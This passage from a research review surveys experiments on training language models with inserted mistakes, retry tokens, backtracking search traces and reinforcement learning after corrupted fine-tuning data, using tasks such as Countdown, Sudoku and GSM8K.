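Retry data could also help even if the model never corrects itself at test time. Each inserted mistake is a labelled example of a quantity that cannot be computed yet, and a model that has seen many of these may choose better the first time. Ye and colleagues do not report how many problems the model solved only because it went back. At p = 0.2, accuracy on the longest medium problems rose by 10 to 14 points with fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, so corrections could explain all of the gain or very little of it.

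*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on corrected mistakes improves a model's first attempts. The researchers trained models to read the sequences of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, from mass spectrometry data. They put a wrong amino acid into most training sequences, followed by a reflection token and the right amino acid, and masked the wrong one. With errors in 90% of the sequences, the share of peptides that the model got completely right rose from 52.1% to 59.9%, averaged over nine species.

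The model used the reflection token in only 4.5% of sequences, and 12.7% of those reflections fixed an error. Reflection therefore corrected errors in at most about 0.6% of sequences, far too few to explain a gain of almost eight points. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to reduced overfitting, because fresh random errors in every batch kept the model from memorising fixed sequences. That explanation cannot apply to iGSM, where the program generated new problems throughout training.

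*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions by eight language models that reason at length, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Kang and colleagues tested what reflection contributes in training by cutting traces off after one to six candidate answers. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points of the gain coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

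The researchers also varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer was later corrected, using the same 6,000 problems each time. Raising that share from 0 to 100% changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 26.9% to 26.6% and left Qwen2.5-7B's at 44.1%. Neither model became clearly better at replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

This is weaker evidence against retry data than it appears, because Kang and colleagues count a correction only if it follows a complete answer. If a model takes back a step halfway through a solution, as in iGSM, and then reaches the right answer, their method counts the first attempt as correct.

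### Retry data for database queries

The closest test of Ye and colleagues' method on a practical task uses SQL, the language for querying databases. In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reasoning steps for 9,135 queries and inserted later steps too early, as fake mistakes. They then continued pretraining OpenCoder, an open code model with 1.5 billion parameters, on either the clean steps or the steps with mistakes. The table gives the percentage of 1,534 test questions for which the model's query returned the right result.

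| Retry rate | All questions | Hardest category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 54.7 | 39.5 |
| 0.1 | 56.5 | 36.8 |
| 0.2 | 58.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.3 | 58.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.4 | 56.8 | 34.6 |
| 0.5 | 57.6 | 37.8 |

All five retry rates gave better overall results than clean steps, and performance did not collapse at a rate of 0.5. But the researchers chose the best variant using the same questions on which they report results, and their error margins include variation from repeated generation but not from repeated training. Scores on the hardest questions rise and fall without a pattern, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

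Raczkowska and colleagues report that the model is less confident in the tokens before BACK than in those after it, which they take as evidence that it really corrects itself. But a model could show the same difference just by learning the pattern in its training data, where an inserted step is chosen at random from later steps and the step after BACK is always the right one.

### A model's own mistakes

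Inserted mistakes may be easier for a model to notice than its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One fifth of the traces contained one to four masked errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step.

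Compared with clean traces, this raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it helped Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 by roughly 10 points but did not help Gemma-3. The word "fails" in the title is therefore somewhat too strong for the Sudoku results.

Wu and colleagues then cut traces off just after an error and had the model continue. Some were inserted errors, made by the program that had damaged the training data, and others were natural errors, made by a model trained only on clean traces. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

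The natural errors were of a familiar kind. In multiplication, the researchers' program exactly reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors they checked, within 10,000 attempts for each. Natural and inserted errors may differ instead in the steps where they occur. An inserted error usually falls on a step that the model can do, so it conflicts with the model's own calculation. A natural error falls on a step that a similar model got wrong, so the wrong result may be the one the model would have calculated itself.

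The amount of training also differed. Wu and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples of at most 1,024 tokens, or no more than 41 million tokens. Ye and colleagues used nearly a thousand times as many tokens for the medium version alone. The errors they inserted were also of the kind their models tended to make. The two results are compatible if learning to correct errors takes far more training than a short fine-tuning run provides.

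Larger models also leave errors in their own text that they would correct elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer was the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

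blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

It averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so reconsidering is always the right choice. In ordinary use, the same word could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

The blind spot looks much smaller for natural errors. When a user presented models with errors that they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they could have corrected. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, as with the natural errors in multiplication.

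Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. In several widely used collections of instructions and replies, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Ye and colleagues had suspected a similar gap in pretraining text, because people usually delete the errors they notice in an article.

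Several newer methods, like that of Chen and colleagues, build training data from a model's own failures. One of them, failure-prefix conditioning, trains a model to continue from the openings of failed answers. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that this makes the model more likely to recover from early mistakes.

A pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) was less successful. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each of a Qwen3 model's failed attempts, and a teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections. Training made the model better at predicting such corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors. The test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the models already solved 86 to 92% of them, so it was unlikely to detect a moderate gain.

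### Can LoRA teach correction?

Ye and colleagues advise against waiting until fine-tuning to introduce retry data. They took models pretrained on clean iGSM traces and fine-tuned them on retry data with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent at a retry rate of 0.2.

| Training | Not masked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining only | 91.8 | – |
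| Clean pretraining, then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA, rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Clean pretraining, then training of all weights | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

LoRA never gained much more than a point, although it used at least half as many tokens as pretraining. Training all the weights worked, but it doubled the total number of tokens and was no better than training on retry data from the beginning with that same total. Masking, which made no difference in pretraining, helped at every LoRA rank. The inserted mistakes may be easier to learn with a small update than the corrections are.

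Yet Li and colleagues later used LoRA to teach a large pretrained model to write long, reflective traces, and its accuracy improved. Tsui also used LoRA, and two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces cut the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B by 76%. After an error in its own reply to a GSM8K problem, the model reached the right answer in 36% of cases, compared with at most 3% before the training. More than 98% of the training traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than new mathematics.

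The most plausible explanation is a difference in pretraining data. Ye and colleagues' model was pretrained on data without retractions, whereas ordinary text contains some. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that OLMo-2, a family of open models, became better at pointing out errors as pretraining progressed. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), pretrained models reflected on their work without being asked in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. Perhaps LoRA can make a rare behavior common but cannot create a new one.

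The experiments also differ in ways that are unrelated to pretraining. The reflective traces used familiar words such as "wait", while BACK was a new token whose meaning the model had to learn. Ye and colleagues applied LoRA only to the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, so most of the network stayed frozen even at rank 256. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on contest problems, which can improve even if the model gets no better at correcting errors.

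Two other studies seem to support Ye and colleagues, though neither is conclusive. In *RetrySQL*, LoRA on retry data reached at most 50.1%, below the 54.7% from training all the weights on clean steps. But Raczkowska and colleagues did not try LoRA on clean steps, so the lower score may be due to LoRA rather than the retry data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a peptide model whose pretraining data did not include the reflection token, and the model never produced the token in tests.

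Training on self-corrections can also make a model retry more often without making its retries more successful. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction with masked errors, then disturbed the model's internal states while it was answering. With more of these examples in the training data, the model started over more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement. The disturbance continued during the second attempt, which may have limited its quality.

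One could test the pretraining explanation more cleanly by mixing a small share of retry data, perhaps 1%, into the pretraining of an iGSM model and then repeating the LoRA experiment. If LoRA closed most of the gap to full retry pretraining, its earlier failure would have come from the lack of retry data in pretraining. If it still failed, the size or placement of the LoRA update would be the more likely cause.

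## Search traces with dead ends and backtracking

In retry data, a program that has the right step deliberately inserts a wrong one. A search takes wrong steps because it often has to follow a branch to determine whether it leads to a solution, so a trace of the whole search contains dead ends and backtracking. The A* traces in the maze experiments also record a search, but they do not mark abandoned branches as failures.

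### A search written out as text

Much of this research uses Countdown, the number game from the wrong-answer experiments. With four numbers, the first move combines one of six pairs using one of four operations, which gives 24 options. The second move has 12 options and the last has four, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths. With five numbers, there are 46,080.

The table follows an example from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025). The target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 78, 22 and 11. The search is depth-first, so it follows one branch to the end before trying the next.

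| Move | Numbers left | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|
| 96 − 78 = 18 | 22, 18, 11 | Continue |
| 22 − 11 = 11 | 18, 11 | Continue |
| 18 − 11 = 7 | 7 | Go back one move |
| 18 + 11 = 29 | 29 | Go back two moves |
| 18 − 11 = 7 | 22, 7 | Continue |
| 22 − 7 = 15 | 15 | Go back one move |
| 22 + 7 = 29 | 29 | Go back two moves |
| 22 / 11 = 2 | 18, 2 | Continue |
| 18 − 2 = 16 | 16 | Stop |

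Every calculation in this trace is correct, so a checker that only verified the arithmetic would find no errors. The mistakes are choices that turn out not to lead to 16. The direct solution keeps the first move and the last two.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced training text that records a search with its dead ends and backtracking. Each entry gives the current numbers, the operation and the numbers left over, and a line such as "Moving to Node #0,0" marks a return to an earlier state. The text omits the rule for choosing what to try first, so a model has to infer it. In the paper's example, the trace lists 30 intermediate states before the search makes 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44.

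### Full searches or shortest solutions

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches using twelve variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. Breadth-first search keeps several branches open at once. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, and the researchers kept the failures in the training data. They trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the searches, and another on a shortest solution to each of the same problems.

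On new problems with familiar targets, the search model solved 51.27% and the shortest-solution model 25.73%. Results for new targets were similar. The search model was trained on only 285,000 solved problems, compared with 500,000 for the shortest-solution model. It also had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

The comparison favours the search model in two ways. It received credit if a correct path appeared anywhere in its output, and the limit of 4,096 tokens left room for many attempts, while the other model made a single attempt of three moves. The search model was also trained on far more text, because both models had the same number of training updates and searches are much longer than solutions.

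Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further on its own output. In one method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model generated searches, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 that succeeded. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6 points.

The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original search had failed. However, each training problem came with a search by only one of the twelve strategies, and another might have solved it. The models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve could solve, which is better evidence that they had gone beyond the searches they learned from.

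### One long search or many short attempts

A model that writes only direct solutions can also make several attempts by sampling independent answers. Qin and colleagues compared this approach with backtracking, using equal compute for both. They trained small models from scratch on either depth-first searches or the same searches cut down to the successful path. The direct model then generated many solutions to each test problem, and they counted the problem as solved if any solution was correct.

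Equal cost does not mean an equal number of tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its sequence, so for a model with L layers and width d, generating T tokens costs

cost = L · (c · T + d · T(T + 1)/2)

where c is the fixed work per token in one layer. With the dimensions of the 17-million-parameter Countdown model, one search of 4,096 tokens costs about 43% more than sixteen solutions of 256 tokens each.

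On Countdown, many direct attempts beat one long search at every budget. On hard 9 × 9 Sudoku boards, the search model was better. The games differ in several ways:

| | Countdown | Hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the search | 3 moves | About 60 empty cells |
| Problems solved by the searches used for training | 57% | 98% |
| Effect of a larger search model | No improvement | Higher accuracy |
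| Better at equal cost | Many direct attempts | One long search |

The second row partly explains the result. A model that copies a search also copies its failures, and the Countdown search solved only 57% of its problems. The model trained on it solved 102 of 200 test problems, which was close to that limit, so a larger model had little left to learn. The search-trained model also tended to reach more dead ends on problems where the original search had reached more. The direct model, which was not trained on that search, found most of its solutions within ten attempts, often far fewer than the depth-first search needed.

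Writing out every step also hurt performance. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each branch, so that the model had to look one move ahead without writing it down, it solved 124 problems instead of 102, about as many as the direct model. They describe the 124 as a superset of the problems solved before, but the new model failed on 19 of the original 102. Mixing 32 search strategies in the training data also helped, but not enough to beat direct attempts.

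### Why depth matters

Qin and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to search depth. Suppose a problem requires k choices, half the options at each choice are right, and wrong options are immediately recognizable. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so three choices take eight attempts on average and ten take 1,024. A search that returns to the last good choice averages two tries per choice, or 20 for ten choices. Backtracking therefore saves little in a three-move game but much more in a long one.

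To test this, the researchers made Countdown deeper by joining two games, so the player had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the search model overtook it. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This narrowed the search model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear. With only 200 test problems per game, differences of a few points are unreliable.

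The games also differ in how early a mistake becomes visible. A Sudoku player can recognise a dead end long before the board is full, as soon as some cell has no legal digit left. A Countdown player usually learns that a branch has failed only after the last move, when abandoning it saves little work. Neither modified game separates the effect of this difference from the effect of depth.

The direct model's success on Countdown depends on a perfect checker that can find a single correct answer among many attempts. When Qin and colleagues took the model's most common answer, it did hardly better than with a single attempt. Voting suits Countdown poorly because its problems often have several correct solutions, but on other tasks too, many independent attempts are of limited use without an easy way to recognise a correct answer.

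After reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same problems, the search model's dead ends no longer matched those of the search it had learned to copy. At the longest length, it solved nearly 70% of the test set, more than that search did. The direct model solved 82 of the 200 problems on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further ones added little.

### How many dead ends to show

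In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly varied the number of dead ends. A program solved each problem, then added a fixed number of wrong branches to the solution, each followed by a return to the last valid point. They fine-tuned models on these traces, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc-1D, in which the model must infer from examples how one row of coloured cells turns into another. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

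| Task | Backtracks per training trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
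| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks, with none needed for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and at least five for Sudoku. The Countdown result is the most convincing, since one backtrack was best for all three models and later for Qwen3.5-2B as well. The Sudoku results support the claim that some backtracking helps, but they don't show how many backtracks are best. Qwen2.5-3B scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which suggests that those training runs failed, and Llama's scores with one, five and ten backtracks differ by less than four points.

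On Countdown, fine-tuning on badly chosen traces was worse than using no traces. Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9% with reinforcement learning alone, but scored lower after fine-tuning on traces with no backtracks or with three. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning alone solved no puzzles.

The number of backtracks in the training traces is also a poor guide to how much a model searches afterwards. A published Countdown trace with one backtrack is only a few lines long, but the paper lists an average output of 796 tokens for the one-backtrack condition, compared with 109 for the condition without backtracks. If these figures describe the trained models, as seems likely, reinforcement learning led to much longer searches than the training traces demonstrated. The single backtrack may have mattered mainly because it gave the model an example of backtracking.

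Cai and colleagues made a first attempt to extend the method to ordinary mathematics. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.7% on MATH after training on solutions with one backtrack and 20.8% after training on solutions with none. But a larger Qwen model had rewritten the solutions with a backtrack, while those without came directly from the dataset. As with the paraphrased solutions in *Shape of Thought*, the gain may come from the rewriting rather than the backtrack.

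### Does the content have to be correct?

To test the effect of correctness, Cai and colleagues sampled traces without planned backtracks from models already trained on each task. They fine-tuned new models on either traces with right answers or traces with wrong answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The two kinds of trace changed final accuracy in the same direction on all but one of the tasks they could compare. For Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the two final accuracies were three points apart.

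By contrast, when Cai and colleagues shuffled the best backtracking traces among problems, reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. Swapped traces had worked well in the maze experiments, but there each trace was still followed by the right answer to the current maze. Cai and colleagues moved each answer along with its steps, so the question did not help a model predict either one. The model trained on this data learned the wording of a search but did not check anything. In a published output, it miscalculates 951 − 48 as 885, goes back, states that 933 matches the problem, and then gives an unrelated expression as its answer.

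### Useful or merely copied?

Models trained on long reasoning traces also backtrack in ordinary language, and several studies have examined whether this helps them. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label the behaviors in 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Self-correction appeared in about 21 to 55% of responses from models trained to reason at length ("thinking models"), compared with 3 to 15% for ordinary ones. For each behavior b, the researchers then calculated its lift:

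lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Self-correction had a modest lift. The behaviors with the highest lift were hardly more common in thinking models than in other models. One of them was confidence calibration, meaning that a response is only as confident as its reasoning justifies.

The table gives lift in percentage points. The first column pools all the language-only models. The second compares eight responses to the same question from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which controls for differences in question difficulty.

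| Behavior | All responses | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Self-correction looks much more useful in the second column. Models correct themselves more often on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, and this lowers the pooled figure. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to be right. The figure for confidence calibration may also be too high, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response. This probably made it more likely to label a confident response overconfident when the answer was wrong.

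The paper's main finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Training to reason at length increases self-correction more than other signs of sound reasoning, but self-correction is still associated with right answers when there is an error to correct. The lift associated with self-correction was also smaller in larger models, falling from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion on a set of visual mathematics problems. All these figures are correlations, so they do not establish what would happen if a model stopped correcting itself.

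Other evidence suggests that some of the behavior is habit. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned for long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the other in 1.0%, so imitation is enough to produce the behavior. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they reflected when they needed to. The reflections took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

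Frequent backtracking can also be a sign that a solution is wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that, in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on contest problems, wrong solutions contained more revisions than right ones, and more bursts of them late in the trace. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that mid-trace changes of approach are rare and usually coincide with lower accuracy. Both patterns would appear if models revised most when they were struggling with a problem, so neither shows that the revisions lowered accuracy.

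### When a dead end is worth showing

Dead ends in training traces should help most when a model cannot foresee them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) creates this condition with a task in which a model has to find its way through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. A legal move may therefore turn out to be wrong several moves later. An exact checker labels the failed branches, and the model learns to name the point it should return to.

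This raised the share of solved networks by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on correct paths alone. The gain was 17 to 18 points on 4 × 4 Sudoku and 13 on Blocksworld, a planning task with stacks of blocks. The largest gain is partly due to the task's design, because even a skilled model cannot predict exits that are hidden from it. In the other two tasks, the model has all the information from the start and can avoid some mistakes by thinking ahead.

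Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved a related result in a simplified setting. Their graph has W branches, each with K pairs of nodes, and L parallel edges join the nodes in each pair. A model returning from a dead end repeatedly reaches nodes where one edge leads towards the start and L edges lead back towards the dead end. Shortest solutions never include a return, so a model trained on them chooses at random at these nodes and keeps going back towards the dead end. Its expected search time grows as W·Lᴷ, whereas a model that has learned to return needs time proportional to W·K. For W = K = 3 and L = 5, these expressions come to 375 and 9.

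In this setting, reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length teaches the model to backtrack. Supervised training on the resulting traces then teaches another model to do the same. The difficulty therefore comes from traces that lack backtracking, not from supervised training itself. The proof covers a model that sees only its last move and does not use the target to choose a branch, so it is weak evidence about how often a capable language model needs to backtrack.

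The second condition is a fast and reliable check. In Countdown, Sudoku and Blocksworld, a program can immediately check whether a move is legal or a goal has been reached, and a model can learn to do the same. Such a check is rarely available for reasoning in prose. A model that cannot distinguish a failed branch from a sound one may abandon correct work or continue with the mistake.

A model also needs a context long enough to hold both the failed branches and the recovery. Gandhi and colleagues limited Countdown to four numbers because searches with five could reach 60,000 tokens. The model must also find the right earlier state in this long text. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 models on Countdown searches and found that this ability depended on how a model encodes positions. Models that encode the distance between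 tokens beat those that encode each token's absolute position in 25 of 27 matched pairs. The same steps can occur early or late in a search, depending on how many branches failed first.

Failed branches can also mislead a model after it has abandoned them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off after a failed branch, and had the models continue. Deleting the failed branch before the model continued raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 14%, and replacing it with a short summary helped less. Because all these traces had ended in wrong answers, their dead ends were probably more harmful than most. Beresnev and colleagues keep failed branches from misleading the model by deleting them from the text as soon as it backtracks. The model may then repeat the same mistake, so one version of their method leaves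 a brief note of what failed.

Training data may likewise contain more exploration than a student needs. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports that Qwen2.5-7B did better when trained without the traces that branched most often. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), models trained on only the beginning and end of each trace did better on average than models trained on the whole trace, while keeping only one end worked less well. The middle of a long trace often contains redundant exploration, so a student may need to see how a search starts and how it succeeds, but not every failure in between.

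## Reinforcement learning after flawed demonstrations

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which could undo the damage from flawed traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this on 360 combinations of error and corruption rate. Training on fully corrupted traces instead of clean ones cut a small model's average accuracy by about two thirds, but reinforcement learning with GRPO then brought every version of the model back to nearly the same level.

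As in the maze experiments, GRPO rewards right answers whatever the trace. If attempt i at a problem earns a reward Rᵢ, for example 1 or 0, training makes it more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Flawed traces could therefore do lasting harm if they left a model unable to solve a problem even occasionally.

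### Realistic errors in school problems

The researchers used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. To find out what mistakes it makes, they trained it briefly with GRPO and examined 601 of its wrong traces on GSM8K problems. Six types of error covered 93.5% of these traces. A program then inserted one error into a clean trace and recalculated the later steps that depended on it.

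In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The clean trace reaches the class size in two steps, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18.

| Error | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
| Random number ("hallucination") | 8 × 2 = 16, 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
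| Wrong number from the problem or trace | 6 × 2 = 12, 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

The error started in either the first or the last equation, and 10 to 100% of the training traces contained an error. The researchers also varied whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. Six error types, two positions, three pairings of trace and answer, and ten corruption rates make 360 configurations. A configuration with only clean traces brings the total to 361.

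A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. Fine-tuning on clean traces gave an average of 43.6%. The average fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, to 13.8% when all were corrupted.

Correct traces with wrong answers did the most harm at this stage, wrong traces with wrong answers did less, and wrong traces with correct answers did the least. The test scores only the answer line, which is where a model trained on correct traces with wrong answers learns to contradict its working. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, probably because they affected more of the trace.

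Random numbers did the least harm of any error type, partly because they ranged from 1 to 1,000, so the same wrong number rarely recurred, whereas a swapped operator follows a rule that a model can learn. Wrong calculations were also random but did more harm, possibly because they were usually closer to the truth, with about half less than 4% off, and so were harder for the model to recognise as noise.

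After GRPO, the average score at every corruption rate was within half a point of the 60.7% for clean traces. The worst of the 360 configurations was 1.8 points below that clean result. Before GRPO, one configuration had scored 0.04%. If that model had learned to write sound steps followed by a wrong answer, it only had to change its last line, and a few correct answers reached by chance may have been enough for GRPO to start correcting it.

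### Eight wrong sums

GRPO without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, and the traces were poorly formatted. To find out how much of a demonstration the model needs, Misra and colleagues wrote "form-only" traces, which have the layout of a GSM8K solution but contain a single addition. One gives 26 as both the sum of 655 and 115 and the final answer, while others contain correct sums. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8 to 256 of these traces before running GRPO on the ordinary GSM8K problems.

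| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Clean GSM8K traces | 60.7 |
| Eight form-only traces with correct sums | 60.9 |
| Eight form-only traces with wrong sums | 69.3 |
| Best set of form-only traces with correct sums | 69.8 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. In the table, the set of eight with wrong sums leads the set of eight with correct sums by eight points, but this difference probably reflects chance variation in training, since nothing about a false sum should make it more useful. The more reliable result is that form-only traces beat every version of the GSM8K traces in all but one case.

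Even that comparison changes two things at once, because the form-only traces have simpler content and the model also trains on them far less. Four passes over eight traces in batches of four give eight weight updates, compared with about 7,000 for the GSM8K traces. Long fine-tuning can narrow the range of solutions a model tries during reinforcement learning, as the researchers note. Fine-tuning on eight clean GSM8K traces would separate the two explanations.

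The model could also solve most of the problems without any demonstrations. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, and no form of fine-tuning added as much as ten points. The demonstrations mainly made correct answers more frequent. Some of the gain at two attempts may come from the scoring program, which accepted an answer only if it followed an exact marker. All these results come from one small model and one set of fairly easy problems.

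Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, offer a reason a little formatting could matter so much. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on mathematical text that included solutions in several formats, then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The models quickly settled on one format, and accuracy rose most during that shift. One model first wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but soon used almost only the second, which was more accurate. A model pretrained on twice as much of the first format settled on that one instead and ended up less accurate. Reinforcement learning can therefore commit a model to a poor format, and a few demonstrations beforehand might steer it towards a better one.

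### Accuracy before reinforcement learning

Across the 361 configurations, accuracy before GRPO barely correlated with accuracy afterwards. Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore not need to check every step of their fine-tuning data. But the final accuracies hardly differed, which left little variation for the earlier scores to predict, and random variation between runs could have hidden a weak relationship.

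*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate relationship in larger models between accuracy after fine-tuning and accuracy after reinforcement learning. For Llama3-8B, the first explained 43% of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.66. The exceptions were systematic. Eight passes over the same traces gave higher accuracy than two after fine-tuning, but lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest traces had a similar effect. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the amount or narrowness of training on the GSM8K traces limited OLMo's improvement.

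Some early advantages last through reinforcement learning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a fine-tuning method that gave three Llama and Qwen models better starting points generally remained ahead afterward.

### Wrong solutions with useful habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, argue that demonstrations must supply more than form. They used PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to train two models on Countdown. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. As Qwen improved, it checked its results and backtracked more often, while Llama rarely did either.

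To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 traces for each set, following instructions to use only certain behaviors. One set combined backtracking with checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The other sets used backtracking alone or with one of those three behaviors.

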